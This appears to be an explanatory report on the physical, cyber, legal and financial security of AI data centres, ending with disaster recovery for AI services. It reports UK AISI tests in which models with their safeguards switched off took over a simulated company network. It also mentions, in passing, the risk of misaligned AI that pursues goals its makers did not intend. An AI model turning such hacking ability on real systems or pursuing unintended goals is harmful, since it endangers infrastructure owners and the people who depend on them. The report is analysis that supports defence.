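| United States | No sector of their own among the 16 official ones | No single agency in charge, and no federal physical standard for private sites |
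| United Kingdom | Critical national infrastructure since September 2024 | Government advice and support in an emergency |
| European Union | Covered by NIS2, a cybersecurity directive | Legal duties that include the physical surroundings of computers |

Witnesses at a congressional hearing in April 2026 testified that no single American agency is clearly responsible for data centre security, according to Skopenow (2026), which sells online investigation software. American Security Project finds that data centres fall under several sectors with different agencies. Those that hold federal systems must meet government rules on physical security. But private companies run at least 70 per cent of the country's critical infrastructure, and the data centres that serve them face a mix of state laws, industry rules and voluntary guidelines. No federal law requires background checks for everyone with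 access to an AI data centre.

The American drone rules might still cover AI campuses. Crenshaw and Roberti quote a definition of critical infrastructure that depends on how much damage the loss of a system would do, whether or not the system belongs to an official sector. A large AI campus could plausibly qualify, though local police might want a clearer answer before jamming a drone.

The British government has also approached the protection of data centres through cyber security law. Its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025, proposed placing legal duties on larger data centres for the first time. They already had critical-infrastructure status, which gives operators help but does not by itself create duties.

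The EU has separate directives for cyber and physical resilience. The Critical Entities Resilience Directive obliges operators in sectors such as energy and transport to prepare for sabotage, terrorism and natural disasters. It exempts digital infrastructure from most of those duties because NIS2, the cybersecurity directive, already covers it. NIS2 requires an "all-hazards" approach that includes the physical environment of a company's systems. EU data centres must therefore consider physical threats, but under a law that covers software in far more detail than physical protection.

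Several organisations want data centres to have a higher official status. The World Economic Forum (2026) published an argument for treating computing as a national utility. Rajic (2026), in *Data Is Physical; Its Security Must Be, Too*, urges policymakers to consider protecting the buildings as data centres expand. The American Security Project has the most detailed proposals: a seventeenth critical infrastructure sector for AI data centres, minimum federal standards for physical and cyber security, more money and staff for CISA, and a body to coordinate the protection of water, power and data.

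A single agency would at least know whom to call after an attack, and could collect reports of physical intrusions, which companies do not currently have to disclose. But the American Security Project also says that overlapping regulations slow construction and leave the market more concentrated. A new sector would add to that problem unless its rules replaced some of the old ones.

Official status as critical infrastructure has not kept hackers out of other industries. CISA reported in 2024 that Chinese government hackers had been inside American networks in four official sectors (communications, energy, transport and water) for at least five years. The FBI identified about 200 affected organisations, according to American Security Project.

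### Who pays when a data centre is destroyed?

Companies long had little reason to plan for a military attack. Hackers test their networks every day, but the first known military attack on a hyperscaler's data centres was in March 2026. AFCOM, an association for people who run data centres, has since published a call for the industry to discuss war with "greater rigor and candor".

An invented example shows why neglecting physical defences made financial sense. A company has a $10 billion data centre and thinks the chance of losing it to a physical attack is one in 10,000 each year, which makes the average loss $1 million a year. It also expects a serious break-in to its network once every 20 years, costing $100 million, or $5 million a year on average. The company would be right to worry more about hackers. If a nearby war raises the yearly chance of losing the building to one in 200, the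 average loss from physical attacks rises to $50 million a year, and physical protection becomes the more urgent problem.

The company may still spend too little, because it doesn't bear the whole loss. Suppose its customers would lose another $20 billion if the data centre were destroyed. The average loss to the company and its customers together is then $150 million a year. Protection that prevented the whole loss for $80 million a year would be well worth it for society, but the company wouldn't save enough to cover the cost.

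Contracts are one reason customers bear so much of the loss. AWS's standard customer agreement has long excused it from liability for failures caused by events beyond its reasonable control, including terrorism and war. Its liability for other failures is normally limited to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. Larkspur, the invented chatbot company, rents 900 accelerators at $3 an hour each, or about $2 million a month. If a strike destroyed them, Larkspur could stop paying the rent, but it would have to bear the lost sales and the cost of rebuilding. Yandex added a clause like AWS's to its terms after drones had already hit two of its sites.

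Such clauses have limits. In March 2021 a fire destroyed a Strasbourg data centre belonging to OVH, a French cloud company. A French commercial court later ordered OVH to pay damages to a customer that had bought backups, because OVH had kept them in the same building as the originals and so failed to provide the protection it had sold. A customer that never bought backups would have a much weaker case, and a provider could more easily excuse a loss caused by war than one caused by fire.

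The position is even less clear for an attack on American property abroad. The American Security Project finds no legal framework defining the US government's obligations to privately owned AI data centres in other countries, or who is liable if a conflict stops them operating.

Insurance could encourage better protection. Insurers often charge less for a building with good sprinklers, and many refuse to sell cyber cover to a company without basic precautions such as two-step login. But ordinary property policies exclude war, so the insurer doesn't pay for damage from a missile strike and has no reason to ask whether the roof could withstand one. An underwriter selling separate war cover will ask, because they will want to know how much damage one strike could do.

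Whether insurance covers an attack can depend on who carried it out. In the United States, a government programme supports terrorism insurance, so an owner with that cover might recover the cost of an attack by an extremist group but not an identical attack by a foreign army. This distinction could be very hard to apply after anonymous sabotage.

Cyber insurance has a similar gap. In 2017 the NotPetya malware, which Western governments attributed to Russia, damaged computers around the world, and the drug company Merck claimed about $1.4 billion under its property policies. Its insurers refused to pay, citing the war exclusion, but American courts sided with Merck. Lloyd's of London responded by requiring that, from 2023, cyber policies in its market exclude the most serious state-backed attacks. Insurance therefore does more to encourage protection against criminals than against states,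 whether the attack is physical or cyber.

### Are cyber defences working?

Drones caused the longest known cloud outages of 2026, and no cyberattack is publicly known to have caused a similar outage at a hyperscaler. Cyber defences are part of the reason, but the comparison doesn't test them fairly, because the data centres that drones destroyed were within reach of armies at war, and it is not publicly known whether those armies tried as hard to disable them by hacking.

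Hackers have seriously damaged at least one smaller target, if their own account is true. In 2024, a group associated with Ukraine's security service claimed to have virtually destroyed a data centre that Russian military, energy and telecoms companies used, according to American Security Project.

The best evidence about what attackers may soon be able to do comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. AISI spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy, which follows many recommended security practices and has no deliberate way in. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the network in all 12 runs, and the earlier GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs it finished (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). Half of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs cost $168 or less. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older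 OpenAI model, had failed every time.

Progress has been quick. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that in April 2026 a model beat the institute's simulation of a small, weakly defended network for the first time. The institute's chief executive said they had expected the new network to take much longer to beat.

Zero Energy was easier than a real target in some respects. AISI had switched off safeguards that should make the public versions of the models much less useful to a criminal. Nobody was defending the network, and a set-up mistake gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. A hyperscaler has security staff on duty at all hours and a far larger, more varied network. The result is therefore much more worrying for an ordinary company than for Amazon or Google.

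Safeguards will also matter less once similar skills appear in open-weight models, because users can remove the safeguards from downloaded models. In 2025 open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the best models in AISI's cyber tests, and the gap has since narrowed, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. If the gap stays that small, a model as good at hacking as GPT-6.2 Astra could become available for anyone to download in 2027. But AISI cautions that the latest improvements may take longer to copy.

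Attackers are already using weaker models. On 24 November 2026 the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers combine automated hacking tools, originally made for companies to test their own security, with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to commercial ones. Attackers reportedly used one such tool to hack the European Commission in October.

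The tools used in these attacks are faster, cheaper and more persistent than human hackers, but the NCSC found that they exploit familiar weaknesses. They are also easy to detect because they generate a lot of network activity, though this could change if someone builds a less conspicuous version.

AI helps defenders as well. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that the developers of Linux, the operating system on most of the world's servers, fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said that AI was helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever. His colleague David Chismon expects attackers to benefit more in the short term, because automated defences are not yet reliable enough.

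A security fix protects only the organisations that install it. A hyperscaler can update its machines within days, but a data centre also depends on local power and water companies, some of which have very few IT staff. CSIS's *Securing U.S. Critical Infrastructure against Evolving Cyber Threats* cites 1,162 recorded cyberattacks on American utilities in 2024, 75 per cent more than a year earlier. In one case, hackers linked to China spent nearly a year inside the network of a small utility in Massachusetts. They caused no blackout, but copied information that could help them cause one later. The law firm WilmerHale warns data-centre developers about this kind of preparation in *Data Center Security* (2026).

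For most organisations, effective defences against cyberattack are known and affordable. The NCSC believes that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all the cyberattacks it has seen. No published advice on physical security offers comparable protection against a military drone, and a company that followed all of it could still lose a building in one night.

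## Who else might attack AI data centres, and why?

Outside the wars of 2026, individuals and small groups have carried out most known attacks over data centres or AI. None of them is publicly known to have put a large AI data centre out of service. A government could do much more damage. Some strategists expect that governments would sabotage a rival's AI if it threatened to give that rival lasting dominance, and they hope the threat of sabotage will deter anyone from seeking such dominance.

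### A plot to bomb an Amazon data centre

In April 2021 the FBI arrested Seth Pendley, a 28-year-old Texan who planned to blow up an Amazon data centre in Virginia. He hoped to "kill off about 70% of the internet", according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of Texas (*Texas Man Sentenced to 10 Years for Plotting to Attack Data Centers*). Pendley believed the FBI, the CIA and other agencies used the servers. He wanted to provoke "the oligarchy" into a reaction that would turn Americans against what he saw as a dictatorship.

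Pendley's plot had little chance of success. He had described it to an informant in January, and the man he took for an explosives supplier worked for the FBI. But people who confide in strangers are easier to catch, so court cases are a poor guide to what a more careful attacker could do.

Even a successful attack would not have stopped 70 per cent of the internet, because no single building carries that much of it. Pendley chose the site for what he imagined was inside, so an operator can't judge its risk of attack only from the work its machines actually do.

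On Christmas Day 2020, a man in Nashville killed himself by setting off a bomb outside a building belonging to the telecoms company AT&T. The explosion cut off phone, internet and emergency-call services in parts of several states. The FBI attributed the attack to personal troubles and conspiracy theories rather than terrorism.

### Attacks on the electricity supply

American substations, which change the voltage of electricity on its way to customers, have been targets for longer than AI data centres. In December 2022 an attack on two substations in Moore County, North Carolina, cut off about 45,000 customers, some of them for days. Later that month two men cut power to thousands of people near Tacoma, Washington, by damaging substations so that they could burgle a shop in the dark. In 2025 a federal court sentenced the neo-Nazi leader Brandon Russell to 20 years in prison for conspiring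 to attack substations around Baltimore.

None of these cases was about AI, but a 2026 case may have been. In June of that year, an explosion and fire damaged a substation in Mesa, Arizona, that supplies a nearby data centre, and a grand jury later indicted a 23-year-old man (Corrado, 2026, *Man accused of causing explosion at Mesa SRP substation*). He faces five felony charges (Rossmann, 2026, *Maricopa County Man Indicted For Explosion At Mesa Utility Substation*). The indictment does not prove that he did it, and the data centre may not have been the target just because the substation supplies it.

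In Germany, an anarchist network called the Vulkangruppe claimed an attack on power cables in Berlin at the start of 2026 that cut power to 45,000 homes and 2,000 businesses. It said it wanted to disrupt the fossil fuel industry and what Lubrano (2026), in *War Against Technology*, calls AI's "power-thirsty data centres". The network has carried out at least 13 attacks since 2011. One stopped production at Tesla's German factory for several days in 2024, and Tesla put the damage at several hundred million euros.

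Attacks like the one in Berlin are a poor way of stopping AI. A data centre usually has batteries and generators, and its operator can often move inference elsewhere. Most households have no backup power, so they are likely to suffer more than the intended target.

### Violence over AI and data centres

In November 2025 an anarchist cell set fire to a construction site in Meudon, France, where the data-centre company Equinix was building a campus for AI. The group accused Equinix of helping to develop military and surveillance technology. Lubrano describes this and several other attacks as converging on similar targets without central coordination.

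Two attacks on people followed in the United States in April 2026. In one, someone fired 13 shots at the front door of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councillor who had supported a local data centre, and left a note reading "NO DATA CENTERS". Gibson and his eight-year-old son were unhurt, according to CBS News' *Indianapolis city councilor says his home was shot at 13 times*. Local opposition to data centres was already widespread but had not turned violent before, according to Axios' *City-County Councilor Ron Gibson stands by data center after shooting* (2026).

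Four days later, a man allegedly threw a firebomb at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and then tried to set fire to the company's headquarters. HSToday's *Texas Man Charged in Molotov Cocktail Attack on CEO Sam Altman's Home* (2026) reports federal charges against a 20-year-old. Local prosecutors also charged him with attempted murder, though nobody was injured, according to Bloomberg Government's *Texas Man Charged With Attempted Murder of Sam Altman* (2026). Investigators say they found writings in which he warned that AI would probably cause human extinction.

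The two cases have little in common beyond their connection with AI, because one concerned a building in a particular neighbourhood and the other concerned the future of humanity. The Counter Extremism Project's *Anti-Tech Extremism and the Data Center Challenge* cautions that two incidents do not amount to a movement.

Yannick Veilleux-Lepage offers one explanation for such attacks in *Beyond Misuse*, an article for West Point's counterterrorism journal. AI can harm people with no one obvious to blame. If an automated system refuses someone a benefit, for instance, its designers may never have heard of that person. Veilleux-Lepage calls this an "accountability gap" and argues that it can redirect anger towards visible people and buildings, such as executives, local officials and data centres. Veilleux-Lepage also considers attacks by insiders, including workers displaced by automation and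 AI researchers who come to believe their own work is wrong.

The theory is plausible, but Veilleux-Lepage does not test it on a representative set of cases or predict how often violence will occur. It also explains some attacks better than others. Gibson's attacker, for example, seems to have known exactly whom to blame for the data centre.

Other incidents are harder to classify. In September 2025, demonstrators in Nepal burned a data centre in Kathmandu and disrupted internet access across the country, according to The Soufan Center (2025), a security research organisation. It wasn't an AI data centre, and the protests were about corruption and unemployment. In June 2026, the American authorities stopped a plot to kill senior officials at a martial-arts event at the White House. The plotters' many grievances included data centres' water use, according to The Soufan Center's *A Year of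 Monitoring* (2026).

Anarchist attacks rarely kill anyone. Left-wing and anarchist groups accounted for 36 per cent of completed, failed and foiled terrorist attacks in Europe in 2025, according to Europol figures that Lubrano cites, but most of their attacks targeted property. Lubrano expects more low-level sabotage and worries that attacks on prominent people will inspire imitators.

### Opponents who break no law

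Lawful opposition to data centres is far more common than violence. In a Gallup poll, seven in ten Americans opposed building AI data centres in their area. New York has introduced a statewide moratorium on very large data centres, and voters in Monterey Park, California, have permanently banned them from the city. The most common complaints are about electricity bills and water.

The Soufan Center monitored posts about data centres, mainly on X and Reddit, over the year to July 2026. It found hundreds that used threatening language, though these were a small fraction of the posts opposing data centres. Most of the direct threats were against infrastructure, and many of the other threatening posts seemed to be figures of speech. Threats can do harm even when nobody acts on them. The treasurer of Saline Township, Michigan, where a disputed data centre was under construction, resigned in May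 2026, citing death threats.

Groups that worry about AI have mostly rejected violence. Many distanced themselves from the attack on Altman's home, The Soufan Center (2026) reports.

Some police forces nevertheless watch peaceful critics. Sledge and Biddle's *Philly Cops Admit That They're Tracking "First Amendment Activity" Critical of AI* (2026) describes a law enforcement document showing that police scan social media for posts against AI data centres. SOFX's *FBI, DHS Track Anti-Tech Extremism as AI Backlash Grows* cites a more specific warning from an intelligence centre in Northern Virginia that anti-government extremists had done preparatory planning for attacks on data centres.

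Opposition alone is almost useless as a warning sign of violence. The seven in ten American adults who are opposed number more than 180 million. Suppose 100 of them are planning violence, and a screening program finds all 100 but also wrongly flags one in every 1,000 peaceful opponents. It would flag more than 180,000 people, and only about one in 1,800 of them would be planning violence. The Counter Extremism Project suggests looking instead for a specific target, the means to attack it and movement towards action.

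Watching everyone may also make violence more likely. Veilleux-Lepage argues that people with similar grievances have turned violent when they believed that they had suffered real harm and had no peaceful way to object. Treating a planning objection as a security threat would strengthen that belief.

### Sabotage on behalf of governments

A government that wants to damage a data centre without starting a war can hire someone to do it. On 18 October 2026, someone attempted arson at a data centre in Vilnius, Lithuania, and the country's prime minister blamed Russia. CEOBS's *The environmental risks from attacks on data centres* (2026) suggests the likelier target was equipment for Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service. European governments have also blamed Russia and its proxies for suspected sabotage of undersea cables.

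Vogt and Kollars warn in a Modern War Institute article that Russia could use similar methods against the large data centres being built in northern Europe. Hired saboteurs would probably do less damage than a missile, but a victim that can't prove who paid them would find it harder to retaliate.

A government may also prefer to capture or isolate a data centre. Vogt and Kollars observe that Taiwan is building AI data centres in the south of the island, which could give China a reason to seize that area intact during an invasion. They think China could also use diplomatic pressure to deny American companies access to their machines in Malaysia.

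### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Iran, Russia and Ukraine attacked data centres as part of wars already under way. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang consider a different motive, stopping a rival from building AI powerful enough to dominate the world. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI.

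Their argument concerns superintelligence, AI that far surpasses human experts at nearly every intellectual task. A country that built and controlled it might be able to overpower all the others, perhaps even by neutralising their nuclear weapons. If the country lost control of it, everyone would be in danger. Rivals would have reason to fear both outcomes, so they would try to stop the project before it succeeded.

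Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, in which neither nuclear power attacks because the other could still destroy it in return. Under MAIM, no country makes an all-out bid for AI dominance because the others would sabotage it. The authors describe a ladder of increasingly serious actions:

1. Spying on the project.
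2. Covert sabotage, for example of a training run.
3. Open cyberattacks.
4. Physical strikes on data centres.
5. Wider hostilities.

They would rather countries never went beyond cyberattacks, and recommend improving those so that nobody needs to use missiles.

A simple calculation shows when a threat of sabotage is believable. Let p be the chance that the project succeeds, L the rival's loss if it does, and C the cost of an attack that would stop it, including retaliation. The rival gains from attacking if

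p × L > C.

Suppose the rival has a 50 per cent chance of losing 100, in arbitrary units, if it waits. Its expected loss from waiting is then 50, so a cyberattack with an expected loss of 5 is worthwhile, but a missile strike with an expected loss of 80 is not. If the rival thinks it would lose its independence and puts that loss at 1,000, its expected loss from waiting rises to 500, and the missile strike becomes worthwhile too.

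The country considering the project can do a similar calculation. If success is worth 100 and the chance of success is 50 per cent, the project is worth 50 on average, so spending 20 on it makes sense. If sabotage has a 70 per cent chance of wrecking the project, its average value falls to 15, which is less than it costs. MAIM depends on governments reaching that conclusion before anyone attacks.

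Like nuclear deterrence, this requires each side to remain vulnerable. The paper cites the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their defences against each other's missiles. It also recommends that governments agree in advance on what each rung of the ladder means, keep advanced chips away from terrorists and reckless regimes, and put large AI data centres far from cities.

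### Would the threat of sabotage work?

**Unclear red lines.** *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) explains that deterrence needs limits that countries can monitor and everyone understands. A missile launch is a clear event, but progress towards superintelligence is gradual, and a company can use the same campus to train a dangerous model one month and answer customers' questions the next. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest watching for AI research with no humans in the loop, because it could speed up progress abruptly. They also suggest that governments use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. But companies can automate research one task at a time, so a rival might not know when they crossed the line.

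**Dispersed or hidden compute.** A large training run is fairly easy to find if it occupies one huge campus, but developers can already spread one over several data centres. Google reported in 2023 that it had trained its Gemini Ultra model that way. Even a successful strike may gain less time than its planners hope. If a country loses a fraction f of its AI compute and the remainder grows by a factor of g each year, it needs

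t = ln(1 / (1 − f)) / ln(g)

years to get back to where it was. The world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025. At that rate, a country that lost 40 per cent would recover in less than six months, and one that lost 90 per cent would need about two years. Supporters can reply that a rival could strike again, or attack the supply of chips so that the stock grew more slowly. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* treats it as an open question whether repeated sabotage is feasible.

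The same paper notes that AI projects would need enough security to keep out terrorists and criminals, but not enough to keep out rival governments. A developer that reached RAND's highest security level, which should stop even the most capable governments, would therefore weaken MAIM. Backup sites for users need not weaken it, since a company can duplicate its inference capacity and leave its training campus exposed.

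Destroying data centres would be a dramatic step for the United States and China, and most past sabotage took place in wartime, according to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. Preventive attacks have some precedent, since Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007, but neither country had nuclear weapons with which to respond. The closer comparison may be the early 1960s, when the United States considered attacking China's nuclear programme before its first test and decided against it.

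An attack could also be misunderstood. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that MAIM works only if the main governments already believe in it. A leader who thinks superintelligence is a fantasy, and so puts p close to zero in the calculation above, will see an attack on a data centre as ordinary aggression and respond accordingly. But the paper, which opposes a race to build such AI, also accepts that an unrestrained race carries its own risk of escalation. MAIM's supporters likewise reply that the alternative to MAIM may be worse.

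**Progress through better methods.** Bombing data centres doesn't destroy what researchers know. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given model to a third each year, a country that lost two-thirds of its accelerators could use the rest to train its planned model a year later. However, its researchers would still need machines for their experiments, and any AI systems doing the research would also need accelerators, so the strike would slow the search for better methods.

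MAIM could also cause harm if it lasted too long. *Against racing to AGI* raises the possibility that several years of stable deterrence would concentrate power in a small group and increase the chance of misaligned AI, meaning systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend.

These objections suggest that cyberattacks and spying are much more likely than missiles, and that the threat of sabotage is more likely to delay a determined country than to stop it. They do not show that governments would refrain from sabotage. Governments might also attack for reasons other than fear of superintelligence. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) presents the Maryland and Sandia model of two rival countries, in which one can attack the other's electricity or water simply to gain an advantage.

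### When is a data centre a lawful target?

Additional Protocol I of 1977, which supplements the Geneva Conventions, sets out what armed forces may attack in a war between states. Under Article 52, a building is a military objective only if it passes two tests:

- Its nature, location, purpose or use must "make an effective contribution to military action".
- Destroying, capturing or disabling it must offer "a definite military advantage" in the circumstances at the time.

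Everything else is a civilian object, which armies may not attack, even in reprisal. Revenge therefore doesn't make a strike on a data centre lawful, though the strike may still be lawful if the site passes both tests. An attacker in doubt about a building that normally serves civilians must presume it is still civilian.

A data centre that runs only an army's command systems would clearly qualify as a military objective, and one that serves only shops and schools would not. Most cloud data centres are harder to judge because they have many tenants, and the military's share of the machines isn't enough to decide. A site may make an effective contribution to military action if an army uses 2 per cent of it to choose drone targets, but probably doesn't if the army uses 20 per cent to book soldiers' leave.

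The second test can protect a site even when the first does not. If the army can move its work to another region within a minute, destroying the building may bring no definite military advantage, while civilian customers without backups could lose everything they store there. But an attacker seldom knows what runs in a building or where the backup is, because cloud providers do not publish this and work can move between buildings from one hour to the next.

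An attack on a site that passes both tests can still be unlawful. Article 51 forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians and their property would be excessive compared with the military advantage, and Article 57 requires the attacker to take precautions to reduce that harm. Deaths in a hospital that lost its computers should count if the attacker could foresee them. Lawyers disagree about whether lesser effects, such as a week without banking, also count, and about whether data is property.

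Russia and Ukraine are parties to the Protocol. The United States and Iran signed it but never ratified it, and Israel did not sign. Customary law binds all states to much the same definition of a military objective, but the United States interprets it more broadly. It counts some economic assets that help an enemy sustain a war as military objectives, a view that most other governments and the International Committee of the Red Cross reject. Under the American interpretation, a data centre that earned a government a lot of money might be a lawful target even if no soldier used it.

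Article 52 applies once a war has begun and does not permit anyone to start one. The UN Charter forbids the use of force except in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval. When Israel bombed the Iraqi reactor in 1981, the Council unanimously condemned the attack. A country that bombed a data centre because of what a future model might do would have an even weaker case, since AI has many more peaceful uses than a reactor that could produce material for bombs.

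### Smoke, fuel and batteries

CEOBS, which studies the environmental effects of war, cites a conservative estimate of 27 wartime attacks on data centres by 17 October 2026. It points out that coverage has focused on lost services, while the pollution is poorly understood. Many data centres are in or near cities, so people nearby may breathe the smoke.

The likely pollutants are familiar from other industrial fires. Burning lithium-ion batteries can release hydrogen fluoride, a toxic gas, and burning cable insulation can produce acidic fumes. Diesel from backup generators can leak into soil, and water from fire hoses can carry chemicals into drains and rivers. The harm depends on the size of the fire, the wind and how quickly people leave.

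Articles 35 and 55 of the Protocol prohibit warfare that is likely to cause "widespread, long-term and severe damage" to the environment. One burning data centre would almost certainly fall below that very high threshold. Under Article 51, an attacker must still weigh the foreseeable harm to people living nearby.

### The risk in countries at peace

Data-centre operators are taking the danger more seriously. The FBI has increased its contact with them, and a company serving 80 per cent of operators reported "an incredible uptick" in security enquiries, according to Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* (2026). In a 2026 survey by AFCOM, more than half of data-centre professionals named people, whether insiders or outsiders, as the biggest security risk. These figures measure concern, and a few widely reported attacks can raise concern quickly.

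There have been few attacks, though the exact number is uncertain. In September 2025 the risk consultancy RANE found only sporadic plots and a few low-level attacks on AI infrastructure, although it expected more violence (*The Coming Violent Backlash Against AI*, 2025). Lubrano notes that there is no comprehensive database of anti-technology attacks, partly because existing databases file them under broader headings such as "left-wing" or "anarchist".

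The world's 12,000-plus ordinary data centres offer a rough comparison. If ten a year suffered serious deliberate damage in countries at peace, which is probably too high, the average risk per site would be about one in 1,200 a year. A famous AI campus might attract more attackers than a little-known data centre, but it usually has better security.

The record for large AI campuses is too short to rule out a much higher risk. If an event has not happened in n independent trials, statisticians often use 3/n as the upper limit of its probability, with 95 per cent confidence. If 100 large campuses had each operated for three years without a destructive attack, the yearly risk could still be as high as 3/300, or 1 per cent per campus. At that rate, the chance of a destructive attack on at least one of the 100 in a year would be 63 per cent.

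The true figure for individuals and small groups is probably well below that limit, because they have rarely managed to do more than start a fire or cut off the power for a few days. The risk from governments depends mostly on whether the host country stays at peace and, if it doesn't, who could reach it. Vogt and Kollars think that data centres deep inside the United States and China have some protection from all but the most aggressive attacks. Those in Taiwan, the Gulf or the countries bordering Russia have much less, and their risk could rise sharply within days.

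## How can AI services keep running when a region is lost?

An AI service can keep running after the loss of a cloud region if a copy of its data, a suitable model and enough accelerators are ready somewhere else. Because spare accelerators are expensive, an organisation that depends on AI has to decide how long it could manage without the service and whom it would serve first.

### Recovery objectives

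Engineers express these decisions as two limits. The recovery time objective (RTO) is how long a service may be down. The recovery point objective (RPO) is how much recent data the organisation can accept losing, measured in time. If a company copies its data to another region every six hours, it could lose almost six hours of data when a region fails just before the next copy, so it can't reliably meet a shorter RPO.

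The two limits can be very different for the same service. A law firm might manage without its AI search tool for a day but could not accept losing a signed contract. Users of a recipe chatbot would leave within minutes of an outage, though few would mind losing yesterday's conversations.

AWS's *Defining your DR strategy* compares four standard arrangements for disaster recovery (DR). The table gives costs as rough shares of the main system's running cost. Most of these figures come from a practitioner's blog post, Barking Iguana's *Choosing Among the Four AWS DR Strategies*.

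| Arrangement | What is in the second region | Recent data lost | Time to recover | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote backup | Copies of the data | Hours | Under 24 hours | 5–10% |
| Dormant standby ("pilot light") | Live copies of the data, with the other machines switched off | Tens of minutes | Tens of minutes | 15–25% |
| Small standby ("warm standby") | The whole system, running at reduced size | Minutes | Minutes | 30–50% |
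| Several active regions | Complete systems, all serving users | Almost none | Almost none | Highest of the four |

A customer can also expand a small standby to full size in advance. A full standby costs about as much as the main system, but it can take over all the work without starting more machines, which matters if the control plane is failing too.

The recovery times are targets for customers who have prepared well, which takes more than copying data. AWS's *Disaster recovery options in the cloud* points out that a customer restoring from a remote backup must also rebuild its network, settings and software in the new region. AWS advises customers to keep the whole set-up as code, so that a program can rebuild it without relying on someone's memory.

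Live copying also copies errors. If a faulty program deletes a thousand records, the deletion may reach the second region within seconds. AWS's *REL13-BP02 Use defined recovery strategies to meet the recovery objectives* (2022) therefore also recommends keeping a way to restore data to an earlier point in time. The earlier copies have to survive the disaster too, and in Bahrain only those stored outside the region survived.

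### What is different about AI

Sending a trillion-parameter model over a 10-gigabit link takes about 27 minutes, so a developer that aims to restore service quickly should keep a copy in a second region. Customers can't do this with a closed model, because only the developer has the model file. A company that has fine-tuned a closed model on its own examples usually can't move the fine-tuned version to another supplier either.

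Accelerators are the harder problem. A dormant standby is cheap because the customer doesn't pay for machines until it needs them, but another customer may be using them by then. Even Anthropic, one of the largest buyers, was "severely compute-constrained" in the spring of 2026, according to the software developer Simon Willison. A small company may not find several hundred free accelerators during a disaster. If it reserves them, the dormant standby costs nearly as much as a full one.

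Some kinds of AI work are also harder to move to another region than others. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (Cruzes, 2026) rates training as hard to move and the analysis of large batches of data as easy, because the analysis can wait. It rates inference as moderately hard, partly because inference should run close to users. Distance matters less for a text chatbot than for a voice assistant.

A conversation in progress can be lost as well. While a model writes, it keeps intermediate results for all the preceding text in the accelerator's memory so that it doesn't have to recalculate them for each new word. This store, called the KV cache, grows to several gigabytes in a long conversation, and *LLMs in Cloud* (2026) gives it as one reason failover is more expensive for language models than for ordinary web services. If the machine is lost, so is the cache. Another machine running the same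 model can recreate it from the text of the conversation, which may be only a few kilobytes, but this takes accelerator time when accelerators are already scarce.

The text and the documents the AI uses both need copies elsewhere. Many services also have a search index, in which a model has turned each document into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Different models produce different numbers for the same document, so a company that switches search models has to build a new index. This can take hours or days for a large archive, so a company with a short recovery time objective (RTO) has to build the new index in advance.

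Prompts don't always transfer well between models either. Developers adjust their prompts until one particular model gives good answers, and another model may ignore a rule or return a table where the software needs a single number. Agents, which carry out multi-step tasks, are even harder to move. If an agent books an appointment and then fails, its replacement may book it again unless the service records completed steps outside the model.

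### How well do fallback models work?

The fallback that requires the fewest changes is to use the same model through another cloud. Anthropic, for example, offers Claude through Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as directly. A customer with accounts at two of these clouds can use the same prompts and keep running if one cloud loses a region, but a fault in the model itself could affect both.

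A second AI supplier also protects against that, provided that the new model receives the earlier conversation. Researchers at Metriqual, which makes software for switching between providers, tested this in *ContinuityBench* (Pandey and Singh, 2026). They wrote 150 conversations in which a user mentions a fact, such as preferring Thai food, and asks about it several messages later. They simulated a failure of OpenAI's model just as the user asked, sent the question to an Anthropic model, and ran the whole test five times. The second model answered correctly in 744 of 750 cases when the software forwarded the full conversation, and in none when it forwarded only the last message.

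The zero was inevitable because a model can't recall a fact it never received. That result doesn't show how often real services lose the conversation, since many applications send the whole history with every request. The 744 is more informative, but recalling one fact is easy, and the study doesn't test whether the second model does the user's actual work equally well.

*CascadeLedger* (2026) studies systems in which a small, cheap model answers first and can pass a request to a large one. When the large model was unavailable, over 99 per cent of requests still got an answer, but the best task score fell from 0.72 to 0.66. A monitor that counted only answers would have missed this drop. The loss probably fell mainly on difficult questions, since those most need the large model.

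An open-weight model on the organisation's own machines doesn't depend on a cloud provider or an AI company. The main limit is the model's size. A model with 30 billion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 60 of the 80 gigabytes of memory on one NVIDIA H100. A trillion-parameter model needs at least 25 H100s. Larger open-weight models have been only months behind the best closed ones on some tests, but an organisation that can afford only one or two GPUs has to accept a weaker model.

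With any of these fallbacks, an organisation may have to reduce its service. It can serve essential users first, limit the length of answers, or postpone work such as overnight reports. It needs to write down its priorities beforehand, because during an outage every department will think its own work is essential.

There seem to be no reliable figures on how often companies practise switching AI suppliers. Barking Iguana suggests testing a dormant standby every quarter and a small standby every month. Small tests can miss faults, however. Pandey and Singh's early software worked almost perfectly with five conversations at a time, but with 100 it mixed up users' histories and preserved the right context in only about 28 per cent of cases.

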